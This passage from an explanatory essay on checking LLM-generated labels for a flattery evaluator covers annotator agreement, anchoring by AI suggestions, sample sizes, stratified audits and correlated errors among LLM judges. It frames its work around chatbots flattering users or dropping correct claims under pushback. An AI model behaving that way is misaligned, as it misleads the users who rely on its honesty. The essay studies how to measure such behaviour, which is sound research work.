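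GPT-4o didn't always write what it was asked for, so the researchers had it relabel every example with a different prompt. They kept a pair only if the two new labels differed, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept.

To test this checker, four people labelled 397 examples for ambition and 500 for envy, and marked the ones they were unsure about as borderline. They agreed well on both concepts, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) of 0.75. Abdelwahab and colleagues then dropped the doubtful examples, such as even splits and three-to-one votes where someone in the majority was unsure. The checker matched the human label on 98% of the remaining 360 examples for ambition and 93% of the remaining 471 for envy.

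Those percentages overstate the checker's accuracy, because the dropped examples are the ones it was most likely to get wrong. In PersonaHate, for instance, the models' labels matched people's ratings far more often where people were unanimous. The ambition checker's accuracy on all 397 examples would be about 94% if it were right on half of the 37 dropped ones, and about 89% if it were wrong on all of them. The same assumptions give just over 90% and 88% for envy.

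A developer should at least report what share of the examples people found borderline, next to the checker's accuracy on the clear ones. A borderline example may have no right answer, in which case it makes no sense to count the checker's label as an error. But the full dataset still contains borderline examples, and the checker had to label each of them yes or no.

The researchers also revised the checker's prompt until its accuracy on hand-labelled examples passed 90%. If they measured the final accuracy on those same examples, as the paper's description suggests, part of it comes from fitting the prompt to them. One person labelled the 500 examples for investigation and the 600 for democracy, and the checker scored 92% on both. With only one labeller, we can't tell how many of those labels other people would have disputed.

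### When experts disagree with each other

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied what a chatbot does when a user rejects its answer, a topic close to flattery. They collected 32,340 replies, and an LLM judge sorted them by whether the chatbot maintained its claim, softened it, abandoned it or replaced it with another. One expert labelled 320 of the replies. A second expert labelled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's.

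| Comparison | Replies | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert and second expert | 100 | 69.0% | 0.54 |
| First expert and LLM judge | 320 | 70.9% | 0.52 |

A kappa of 0.52 is close to the experts' agreement with each other, which was only 0.54. Their disagreement also limits the score that any judge could get. The two experts gave different labels to 31 of the 100 replies, and on each of those a judge can match at most one of them. Its average agreement with the two experts therefore can't exceed 69% plus half of 31%, or 84.5%, so a judge that reached 80% would be close to the maximum.

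The experts agreed on 69 of the 100 replies. This judge chose their label on only 44.9% of those and contradicted both experts on the other 38. The similar kappas therefore don't show that the judge was about as good as a second expert, because kappa doesn't measure which replies each got "wrong", and those differed greatly.

Most of the disagreement was over how far the chatbot had changed its claim. When the researchers merged "maintained" with "softened" and "abandoned" with "replaced", the judge matched the experts' shared verdict 85.2% of the time. If the flattery company only wants to know whether a chatbot dropped a correct claim under pressure, these two broader categories would give it more reliable labels, but they would no longer identify cases where the chatbot hedged a correct claim to please the user.

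### The alternative annotator test

None of this says how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule. A model may replace a human annotator if it agrees with the other annotators about as well as that person does. The test needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 examples. If the flattery company has three experts, Ana, Ben and Chloe, label the same 100 answers, it works like this:

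1. Set Ana's labels aside.
2. For each answer, work out what share of the other experts agree with the model, and what share agree with Ana.
3. Count the answers on which the model does at least as well as Ana, and the answers on which Ana does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether Ana's lead is smaller than an allowance, ε, which the model gets because it is cheaper. In the paper's experiments, ε is 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled non-experts and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers.
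5. Do the same for Ben and for Chloe, with a correction for running several tests at once.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the experts, which here means two of the three.

Suppose Ana is closer to the other experts on 18 answers, the model is closer on 12, and they tie on 70. Ana does at least as well on 88% of the answers and the model on 82%, so Ana leads by 0.06. The average lead has a standard error of about 0.055, which gives

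t = (0.06 − 0.20) / 0.055 ≈ −2.6

A lead as large as 0.2 is therefore unlikely (p is about 0.006), and the model wins against Ana. With the crowdworker allowance of 0.1, t would be only about −0.7 and the model would not win. So a model can pass this test while being somewhat worse than the experts it replaces, and the researcher's choice of ε determines how much worse it can be.

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Models did worse on the datasets that experts had labelled. With plain prompts, GPT-4o won against three of the four experts who rated chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers. On the other two expert-labelled datasets, which covered MT-Bench conversations and summaries, no model won against any expert. The MT-Bench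 failure might reflect a shortage of data, since each expert had labelled only about 82 items. The summaries had thousands of ratings per expert, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failure there.

The test has to follow each annotator across many examples, but often different people label different examples, or nobody recorded who labelled what. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by ignoring who gave each label. It draws three human labels for each example, swaps one for the model's, and measures whether the three labels now agree less. It repeats this on many random resamples of the data. By default, the model may increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If people's agreement is 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, their disagreement is 0.4, so agreement may fall as low as 0.56.

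About 100 examples were often enough for the test. Across 201 combinations of model and dataset, the model passed in 35% with a standard prompt and in 47% with whichever of five prompting methods worked best. The researchers recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is hardly any shared judgement to preserve.

Both tests treat the annotators' shared view as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for category labels, a model that always predicts the majority vote gets a perfect score on their measure. If most annotators make the same mistake, a model has to make it too to meet that standard. If the annotators were the outsiders who rated too many ToxiGen statements as toxic, a model that did the same would pass. Omar and colleagues make a similar point about smaller groups whom the majority outvotes, and suggest running the test separately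 for each group.

The annotators also need to label blind. If they have seen the model's labels first, the test partly compares the model with itself.

### How far a suggestion moves people

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how large this effect can be. They hired 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main dataset was 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccination in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic. Workers marked which of 20 labels applied to each quote, such as "not wanting to get the virus" or "mistrust or skepticism". Five people annotated each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

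Each worker saw one version of the task:

- no suggestions;
- a list of GPT-4's labels under the heading "Suggested tags";
- the same list with a note that it came from AI;
- GPT-4's labels already highlighted in the form.

The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the crowd also chose.

| Workers who had to choose a label for it to count | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
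| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Telling people that the labels came from AI evidently didn't put them off.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the crowd's labels to grade GPT-4, as a developer would. They calculated its F1 score from precision (the share of GPT-4's labels that the crowd also gave) and recall (the share of the crowd's labels that GPT-4 also gave):

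F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 means that the two sets of labels are identical. GPT-4's labels, which were the same in both comparisons, scored 0.47 against the labels of people who hadn't seen its suggestions and 0.79 against the labels of people who had. When the crowd saw Llama 3.1 70B's suggestions instead, Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. On the label for health education and support, GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76, an increase that would make a useless labeller look respectable.

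The suggestions also changed the findings about New Yorkers. Without them, the crowd found 4 quotes in which someone had based a vaccination decision on data, compared with 19 when it could see GPT-4's list.

Some of the new labels may have been improvements, since people might overlook a label among 20 and recognise that it fits once somebody points it out. The experiment can't show which labels were better, because the task was subjective and the workers' agreement without help was low to moderate. A developer who grades a model against labels that the model suggested can't tell either, and will see a high score whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse.

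The usual safeguards didn't help much either. Taking the majority label from five people offered little protection because all five saw the same suggestion. Sharing a suggestion also raises their agreement, which developers usually take as a sign of good labels. Schroeder and colleagues included check questions on quotes where almost everyone had agreed in an earlier round. Workers failed 11.6% of these, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. Although the questions could catch workers who hadn't understood the task, they weren't designed to catch those who accept a plausible wrong label.

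Workers took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, spending 66 to 79 seconds on a quote compared with 54 seconds without them. Part of the increase may come from an extra question asking how helpful the suggestions were. Workers also reported feeling more confident with the suggestions.

### Are experts harder to sway?

These were crowdworkers with no special knowledge of the subject, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that experts might be less easily led. The closest test with experts is *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), which recruited 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, each marked right or wrong, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw four right answers, which deserved an 8, and the others saw one, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed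 the grade to either a colleague or an AI system, and the teachers then gave their own grade.

When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' grades were off by an average of 1.4 points if the 5 came from a colleague and 1.6 if it came from AI. The paper's main figure, a 22% larger error with the AI label, comes from a model that adjusts for differences between teachers and regions. The plain averages differ by about 14%. When the 5 was too generous, the average errors were 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

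The teachers were readier to let an AI grade stand when it was strict, so they didn't simply trust AI more. Their opinions of the grader's ability seem to explain much of this, but Goulas and colleagues asked for those opinions after the grading, so a teacher might have formed them to justify the grade. The effect looked strongest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, though the comparisons between groups are uncertain.

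Every teacher saw a suggested grade, so the experiment tests whether the suggestion's source matters, but not how much seeing a suggestion changes a teacher's grade. The errors are still worryingly large. The correct grade was 2 out of 10, which anyone could work out by counting the ticks. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would have been 3 points off, and the average teacher was off by about half that. Some teachers may have had another reason for grading too high, such as a dislike of giving a child 2 out of 10 whatever grade is already on the page.

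Experts can also pay too little attention to a machine. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own assessments, which exaggerates how much it means when the two agree. The August 2026 version also reports both mistakes. The researchers conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid them, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a human than to a human with AI help.

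None of these experts were labelling data for an evaluator. Teachers grading an exercise come fairly close, since an LLM judge also scores answers against criteria, but the correct answer to their exercise was easy to see. Judging flattery is more like judging the New York quotes, where people could reasonably disagree. I expect a suggestion to have more influence there, but Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity could push experts towards either the AI's advice or their own judgement.

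### Criteria that change during the labelling

An expert's standard can shift even when there is no suggested label on the screen. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift. They watched developers build LLM evaluators and found that people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading.

Suppose the flattery experts start with the rule that an answer is flattery if it agrees with the user more than the facts support. After 80 answers, they reach one that says nothing false and gives the café owner the right figure, nine months, but only after three paragraphs about the owner's vision and courage. If they label it flattery, they have changed the rule, and some of the first 80 labels are now wrong. The company would need to record which version of the rule each label followed and have the experts recheck the early ones.

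Abdelwahab and colleagues drafted a definition of each concept and had an LLM generate examples without showing it the draft. Each researcher then labelled the examples independently, using both the draft and intuition. They added anything their intuition relied on that the draft didn't mention, and deleted parts that turned out not to matter. After two or three rounds they had a final definition. They defined envy, for example, as resentment or discontent at another person's perceived advantage, which the envious person lacks and wants.

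Some examples are still hard to judge. In one from the envy data, a speaker wants to wear another athlete's Olympic gold medal while the crowd cheers. It is labelled envy, but the speaker expresses a wish and no obvious resentment.

Before any expert starts work, a project can screen its guideline for the kinds of gap that recur across subjects. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting frontier models, recommends this because experts are too expensive to use for finding such gaps. The advice comes from the team's practical experience. Screening should help with disagreements that come from vague instructions, but it can't do much when experts understand the instructions and still see the case differently.

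EvalAssist, an IBM tool for writing an LLM judge's criteria, helps with the less predictable gaps by generating test examples, including borderline ones. An expert who reads 50 typical answers may never find out that the rule doesn't cover excessive but accurate praise. A borderline generated answer makes the expert decide before the company has thousands of labels to revise. But what counts as borderline depends on the generator, and Lago and colleagues found that explicitly asking generators for ambiguous texts had no consistent effect on how hard the texts were. Real answers that experts disagree on would be a good supplement.

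The experts' criteria may also drift towards the generator's output. If they refine their rule by reading generated flattery, and most of it is gushing praise, the rule will cover praise in detail and dropped objections only thinly. If the experts can also see the model's labels, it would be hard to tell whether they had learned something about flattery or had adopted the model's interpretation of it. Schroeder and colleagues describe this happening to the concept of health education and support, which shifted towards GPT-4's interpretation.

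### What might reduce the pull

The simplest remedy is to have experts choose a label before they see the model's. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* reports similar advice from a pilot of AI marking, that academics should make their own notes on a student's work before reading the AI's feedback. The article doesn't describe a measured effect, but the New York experiment gives good reason to expect one, at least for the first label, because experts would choose that label before seeing the model's.

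The effect of then showing the expert the model's label, and letting them change their mind, is less clear. It might help the expert catch slips, or it might bring back the anchoring. The company should keep both labels. It can use the first to measure agreement with the model and the second, if it seems better, for training. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) used a similar before-and-after design with 372 Danish doctors, who made decisions about urinary infections before and after seeing a test result from either AI or an ordinary dipstick. Recording both decisions makes it possible to measure how far each doctor moved.

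To measure whether experts are paying attention to the labels they approve, the company plants some deliberately wrong labels among the real ones and counts how many the experts correct. Say it plants 40, and the experts correct 30 of them along with 60 errors that were already there. If planted and original errors are equally easy to spot, the experts catch 75% of both, so the data originally had about 80 errors and about 20 of those remain.

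Someone has to invent the planted errors, and these are likely to be more obvious than a generator's own, which weakens the test. The teachers' results also suggest planting both honest answers labelled as flattery and flattery labelled as honest, because reviewers may catch one kind of error more readily than the other. Planted errors only help detect whether the label sways reviewers. I know of no experiment showing that reviewers who expect planted errors become harder to sway.

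A second reader helps only if they work independently. Five crowdworkers who saw the same suggestion were not independent of one another. Alnasser and colleagues used a second expert who saw neither the judge's labels nor the first expert's, and this revealed that the four categories were hard to apply, which one expert alone could not have shown. Disputed examples can then go to a third expert, or, if many are of the same sort, the team can revisit the guideline.

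Schroeder and colleagues also propose showing the model's confidence, or several alternative labels instead of one, but they didn't test either idea. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), an article about the Greek study, lists simple, low-cost changes to how teachers work with AI among future projects.

The flattery company could measure how much the existing label sways its own experts without waiting for that research. It would hide the label on a random half of the answers and show it on the other half. If the experts agree with the label 92% of the time when they can see it and 80% when they can't, then showing the label raises agreement by an estimated 12 points. With 500 answers in each half, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way.

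## Which examples should experts check, and how many?

The flattery company has 10,000 generated examples and only a few experts. The POLLUX experts spent three minutes on each example. At that pace, checking all 10,000 would take 500 hours, and three working days would cover about 450.

The company might want experts to check labels so that it can estimate what share are wrong and decide whether the data is good enough to train on, or so that it can find and correct as many wrong labels as possible. Examples chosen for one of these purposes are usually poorly suited to the other.

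### Random samples and their margins of error

The usual way to estimate an error rate is a simple random sample, in which every example has the same chance of selection. The number of checks it takes is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here p is the error rate the company expects and e is the margin of error it will accept. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, so about 95 in 100 samples of this size would give an estimate within the margin. Estimating an error rate of 5% to within 2 percentage points takes

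3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456 checks

Getting within 1 point takes four times as many, about 1,825.

The company has to guess p before checking any labels. If it has no idea, it can use 0.5, which gives the largest n. *IncompeBench* (2026), a test collection for music search, did this for its model-assigned labels and arrived at 385 checks for a margin of 5 points. That figure is cautious, because if only 5% of the labels are wrong, 385 checks give a margin of about 2 points.

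Once a dataset is large, its size barely affects how many examples need checking. The figure of 456 is for an unlimited supply of examples, and correcting it for a dataset of 10,000 lowers it to 436. The correction matters more for small datasets. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) had 1,220 model-labelled records of how developers had changed agent skills, which are reusable instructions for AI agents. It needed 293 checks, compared with 385 for IncompeBench.

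If the experts find no errors, the formula doesn't help, because an error rate of zero gives a margin of zero. If 3% of the labels are wrong, the chance that 100 random checks find none of them is 0.97^100, or about 5%. So after 100 clean checks, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%. In general, zero errors in n checks give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which is 6% for 50 checks and 1% for 300.

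All of these figures assume that the expert is always right, and they leave out anchoring and disagreement between experts.

### Looking where errors are likely

Checking a random sample is a slow way to find errors. If 5% of labels are wrong, an expert reads on average 19 correctly labelled examples for every mislabelled one.

Uncertainty-first sampling sends experts the examples on which a model's confidence is lowest. Nasrabadi used it for the bank's safety classifier. The method works well near the boundary between two labels, but it misses errors that the model makes with high confidence. For example, GPT-5.2 tends to label comments about border control as hostile, and the method would miss these errors if the model's confidence in those labels were high.

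In disagreement-first sampling, other models label the data, and experts check the examples where the new labels differ from the existing ones. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) repairs two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas in formal logic. An LLM judges whether each formula matches its sentence and answers "yes", "no" or "?", using "?" when the sentence is ambiguous or the LLM is uncertain. Human reviewers can then concentrate on the most likely errors. This method can catch wrong labels that the generator was confident about, but only if the other models don't make the same mistake.

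Neither kind of targeted sample shows how common errors are, and either can mislead about which kind of error is most common. The agent-skills researchers checked all 35 records on which the labelling model had reported low confidence, as well as their 293 random ones. In the random sample, the two auditors added 136 labels and removed 30. In the low-confidence records, most corrections removed labels. If the researchers had checked only those records, they would have concluded that the model applied too many labels, when it usually applied too few.

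To see how targeting affects the estimate, suppose a classifier has low confidence on 1,000 of the flattery company's examples and high confidence on the other 9,000. If 20% of the low-confidence examples and 2% of the high-confidence ones have wrong labels, the dataset contains 200 + 180 = 380 wrong labels, or 3.8%. The table shows what the company could expect from 400 checks.

| How the company spends 400 checks | Errors found | Share of checked labels that are wrong | Estimate for the whole dataset |
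|---|---|---|---|
| 400 at random | 15 | 3.8% | 3.8%, give or take 1.9 points |
| 400 from the uncertain group | 80 | 20% | None |
| 300 from the uncertain group, 100 from the rest | 62 | 15.5% | 3.8% after weighting, give or take 2.5 points |

The 15.5% in the last row is four times too high, because three-quarters of the checks came from a group that makes up a tenth of the data. To correct it, the company multiplies each group's error rate by the group's share of the dataset:

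0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%

The split design finds four times as many errors as the random sample, but its estimate is less precise. Each of the 100 checks in the large group stands for 90 examples, so one more error there would raise the estimate by 0.9 points.

The company can't correct the second row by weighting, because it has no checks from the large group. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what such a review can establish. Even if the experts read all 1,000 uncertain examples and found the 200 wrong labels, the other 9,000 could all be right or all be wrong, so the overall error rate could be anything from 2% to 92%. It is therefore worth checking a small random sample of the unreviewed examples, however good the targeting is.

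### Dividing the data into strata

The split design is a simple case of stratified sampling. The company divides the data into groups called strata, draws a random sample from each and weights the results. It could use one stratum for each label, language, generator or method of generation.

How to divide the checks among the strata depends on what the company wants to know. Choi and colleagues compared ways of dividing them in a simulation based on 8,000 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% of the questions correctly and stated its confidence in each answer. Choi and colleagues sorted the answers into confidence bands, simulated a person checking 200 of them, and repeated this 5,000 times. The estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points when every band got the same number of checks, and by 2.46 when larger bands got proportionally more. The ideal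 division reduced the error only slightly further, to 2.41, and it requires knowing in advance how much the results vary within each band.

The standard formula gives a typical error of about 2.8 points for a simple random sample of 200. Dividing the checks among the confidence bands in proportion to their size therefore reduced the error a little, but dividing them equally made it considerably larger. The bands differed greatly in size, so equal division put many of the checks in bands with few answers.

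The models' stated confidence was often far too high. The method still works because it uses confidence only to sort the answers and gets its accuracy figures from the checks. The company could also sort its examples by an LLM's confidence without relying on the scores being accurate.

Equal strata are still the better choice for comparing groups with one another, since a group with three checks can't be compared with anything.

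The flattery examples are also related to each other, because the company generated all 10,000 from 200 expert-labelled seed answers, about 50 from each. A bad rewrite early on can cause errors in many of the examples derived from it. Checking ten examples from each of 46 randomly chosen seeds would be convenient, because the expert would have to understand each situation only once. *Large-scale dataset of automatically classified rhetorical sections in scientific papers* (2026) sampled 100 complete papers instead of individual section headings for a similar reason, since the right label for a heading often depends on the text and headings around it.

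The cost is that errors within a family tend to occur together, so the tenth example adds less information than the first. If the correlation between errors in the same family is 0.2, the 460 checks are worth only

460 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 164 independent ones

The margin of error for a 5% error rate would then be about 3.3 percentage points instead of 2. A simple random sample of the whole dataset avoids this problem.

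### How SynthAVE checked 12,726 labels

Amazon's *SynthAVE* combined disagreement-first review with a stratified audit. Each example pairs a product description with a claim about one attribute, and the label records whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If a laptop stand has "Silver Finish" in its title, the text supports a claim that the stand is silver, contradicts a claim that it is black and does neither for a claim about its weight. A generator wrote the descriptions to fit labels chosen in advance.

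Seven language models then labelled all 12,726 examples, each using three different prompts. These 21 judge configurations cost $290.50 to run. Their majority vote differed from the original label on 1,416 examples, and an expert decided the label for each of those.

This was an efficient use of the expert's time, because the original label was wrong in 946 of the 1,416 cases (66.8%). The expert was also necessary, because the panel was right in only 786 cases. In 470 the original label was right, and in 160 both were wrong. Letting the panel's majority vote overwrite the labels would have corrected 786 errors and added 470 new ones.

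That left 11,310 examples on which the panel agreed with the label. An expert audited 400 of them, 100 from each of four languages. The researchers chose 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed and 300 on which some had dissented.

| Stratum | Examples | Checked | Wrong labels found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel disagreed with the label | 1,416 | 1,416 | 946 | 66.8% |
| Panel agreed, with some dissent | 6,698 | 300 | 12 | 4.0% |
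| Panel agreed unanimously | 4,612 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The expert overturned 12 of 400 labels, or 3.0%. But three-quarters of the audited examples had some dissent, compared with 59.2% of the 11,310, so the 3.0% is too high. Weighting the two strata by their real shares gives

0.592 × 4.0% + 0.408 × 0% = 2.37%

The researchers could now estimate how good the labels were before any expert review. The examples with agreement make up 88.9% of the dataset and the others 11.1%, so the error rate was

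0.889 × 2.37% + 0.111 × 66.8% ≈ 9.5%

The original labels were therefore about 90.5% accurate. Without the audit, the researchers would have counted only the 946 known errors and estimated the accuracy at 92.6%. After the expert corrected the disagreements, only the first term remained, 0.889 × 2.37% ≈ 2.1%, which gives 97.9% accuracy for the released labels.

The weakest part of the estimate is the zero. It rests on 100 checks, which leave an upper bound of about 3%, and it stands for 4,612 examples that nobody otherwise looked at. With 3% in place of 0%, the calculation becomes

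0.592 × 4.0% + 0.408 × 3% ≈ 3.6%

The released labels would then be about 96.8% accurate, and the original ones about 89.4%. The published 95% interval for the released labels, 96.7% to 99.0%, includes uncertainty about the examples with dissent but treats the zero as exact. If both strata were at their upper limits, accuracy would be 95.7%, though both are unlikely to be that high.

The 97.9% figure also depends on the expert having decided all 1,416 disagreements correctly. Those were probably the hardest examples in the dataset. If the expert got 5% of them wrong, accuracy would fall by another 0.6 points.

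A second annotator relabelled the 400 audited examples without seeing the first expert's verdicts. The two reportedly agreed on 395, and the second overturned only 5 of the panel's labels. These figures are inconsistent. If the first expert overturned 12 of the panel's labels and the second disagreed with the first on only 5 examples, the second must have overturned at least 7. The first expert's count of 12 is safer to use.

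### Why 21 judges were worth fewer than three

On average, a single SynthAVE judge was right 88% of the time, and the majority verdict of all 21 judges was wrong on 630 of 12,726 examples (5%). If 21 judges with that accuracy made their mistakes independently, the majority would be wrong on fewer than 1 in 100,000 examples.

The judges tended to be wrong about the same examples. In one, the product is a wall clock and the claim is that it has no alarm. The description doesn't mention an alarm, so the correct label is that the text leaves the question open, but the panel labelled the claim as supported. Every judge that assumes unmentioned features are absent makes this mistake, whatever prompt it gets.

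Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the effect with a formula from survey research, the same one that shrank the 460 checks to 164. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, then

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

A correlation of 0 means that one judge's mistakes reveal nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always go wrong together. *SynthAVE* found an average of 0.36, so its panel had

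21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36) ≈ 2.6 effective votes

The average of the 21 votes varies about as much as the average of 2.6 independent votes would. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because with a correlation of 0.36 the equivalent number of independent votes can never exceed 1/0.36, or about 2.8.

Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each item was the majority verdict of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the correlation between the models was 0.39 and the panel had 2.2 effective votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member on 71.8%. In a simulation, nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses were right on about 94%.

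The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas judges with independent errors would have been wrong on about 0.02%. SynthAVE found no errors in 100 checks of its unanimous labels, but its task has clearer answers, and those labels had also matched the label the generator was aiming for. Judging flattery is probably closer to Kohli's task, where people often disagree too, so the company shouldn't assume that unanimous labels are safe to leave unchecked.

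Counting the votes differently, by giving more weight to accurate judges or estimating each judge's typical errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly.

The two papers differ on whether a panel beats its best member. In Kohli's four tests, the panel never won by more than 0.2 points, while SynthAVE's full panel scored about 95% and its best single judge 92.1%. But SynthAVE's comparison favoured the panel, because the researchers had accepted most of the reference labels on the basis that the panel agreed with them. A judge that disagreed with the panel on those examples was therefore marked wrong.

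Choosing models from different companies helps somewhat. In SynthAVE, the correlation was 0.53 between prompts given to the same model and 0.34 between different models. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Kohli found less benefit, and the three most correlated pairs in its panel each combined models from different companies.

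The problem may also grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Switching to another kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with cheaper models built for making decisions, and found that both kinds tended to go wrong on the same items.

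With disagreement-first review, experts therefore never see the errors that the judges share with the generator. If both label warm but accurate praise as flattery, every judge's label will match the generator's and no expert will check the example. The company can measure how serious this problem is before relying on a panel. Kohli's estimate of the number of effective votes stabilized after about 200 items with trusted labels, and the company already has that many.

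### How a low error rate can hide a bias

Suppose that 500 of the company's 10,000 examples are in one dialect, and that 40% of those have wrong labels, compared with 1% of the rest. The total is

500 × 40% + 9,500 × 1% = 200 + 95 = 295 wrong labels

This is under 3% of the dataset, and many developers would be happy with it.

The overall rate doesn't measure how the 200 dialect errors affect the evaluator. Suppose speakers of the dialect use affectionate forms of address that the labelling model mistakes for flattery, and that half of the 500 dialect examples are honest answers. If all 200 errors are honest answers labelled as flattery, then 450 of the 500 examples are labelled as flattery. The evaluator can learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of flattery, and would then flag honest answers to the people who speak it.

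A simple random sample of 200 would contain about ten dialect examples. The experts would find about six errors, four of them in dialect examples. Anyone who looked only at the total would report an error rate of 3%. Someone who checked the dialect examples separately would see 4 errors in 10 and might become suspicious. But with so few examples, the true dialect error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, and another sample might contain only one or two dialect errors.

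If the company instead draws 100 examples from the dialect, the experts should find about 40 errors. That puts the dialect's error rate between roughly 30% and 50%, which is enough to show that something is wrong. To report the error rate of the whole dataset, the company must weight these 100 checks down to the dialect's 5% share. Adding them to the random 200 without weighting would overstate the rate, giving 46 errors in 300, or 15%.

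The company can only do this for groups it has thought of and recorded. It should therefore store the language, dialect, topic, generator and prompt with every example, since reconstructing them later is much harder. It also can't do 100 checks for every group. Twenty groups with 60 checks each would take 1,200 checks, and a group where experts found no errors could still have an error rate of 5%. It makes sense to start with groups that the evaluator could treat unfairly and groups the generator is known to handle badly.

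*SynthAVE* shows that error rates can differ widely between groups of examples and that these differences are hard to confirm. The panel's error rate was 5% overall but 14.5% for wall art and zero for microphones. Each of those categories had only about 60 examples, and the highest error rate among many small groups is always partly due to chance. The audit overturned 5 of 100 labels in Italian and 1 of 100 in French. The researchers note that at least 1,000 checks per language would be needed to tell whether that difference is real.

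### What papers report about their audits

Few researchers calculate how large a human check needs to be. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 recent papers in which people had evaluated long texts written by models. Among papers that gave a sample size, the median was 170 texts, and the median number of judges was three. In none of the papers had the researchers calculated in advance how many texts they needed. The number of texts was missing from 15% of papers and the number of judges from 23%, and only 9% reported any statistical measure of confidence. Most of these papers evaluated finished systems, not training labels, but 170 checks would also give an imprecise estimate of label errors. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the margin of error would be more than 3 percentage points.

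Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight leading journals and found 27 papers that used a language model to measure something, such as whether a post was offensive. The papers included 50 measurement tasks. For eight of these, the researchers reported no check of any kind. For six, the researchers compared the model with human labels but didn't report how well the humans agreed. One of the human-labelled samples contained 50 posts out of 68,000. Fifty checks would be too few for a dataset of any size, and 456 would be plenty for this one, so the 68,000 makes the sample look worse than it is.

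*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers on using language models as annotators. Many recommended this use without rigorous validation, and only four raised the concern that labelling errors could change a study's conclusions.

How researchers choose the examples can matter more than how many they check. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), a model labelled texts for distorted patterns of thinking, and experts compared its labels with the original human ones without knowing which were which. Blind comparison is a good design, but the experts saw only texts to which the model had given the same label five times. Those texts made up 31.54% of the data and were presumably the easiest to label, so the experts' verdict can't be applied to the rest.

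Researchers also have to decide what counts as an error. *MIRROR* (2026) tests whether language models know the limits of their knowledge. One of its authors audited 420 of its automatic labels and disagreed with 42. The author attributed 41 of these disagreements to ambiguous items or to software that had misread a model's response, and counted one as a genuine labelling error. The paper reports both the resulting error rate of 0.24% and the disagreement rate of 10%. For someone training an evaluator, a label based on a misread response is just as wrong as any other incorrect label. Five people also labelled 600 items blind and agreed unanimously on 85.5% of them.

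Some datasets have no human check. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, had five language models sort 3,133 requests into those that ask for working code and those that ask for information. The models agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.876. Young and Moody call the resulting labels validated, but acknowledge that nobody compared the models' performance on this task with people's. They argue that a majority verdict is safe because models from different companies are unlikely to share the same mistake, but Kohli's results contradict this assumption. One person could have checked a random sample of 100 requests in an afternoon.

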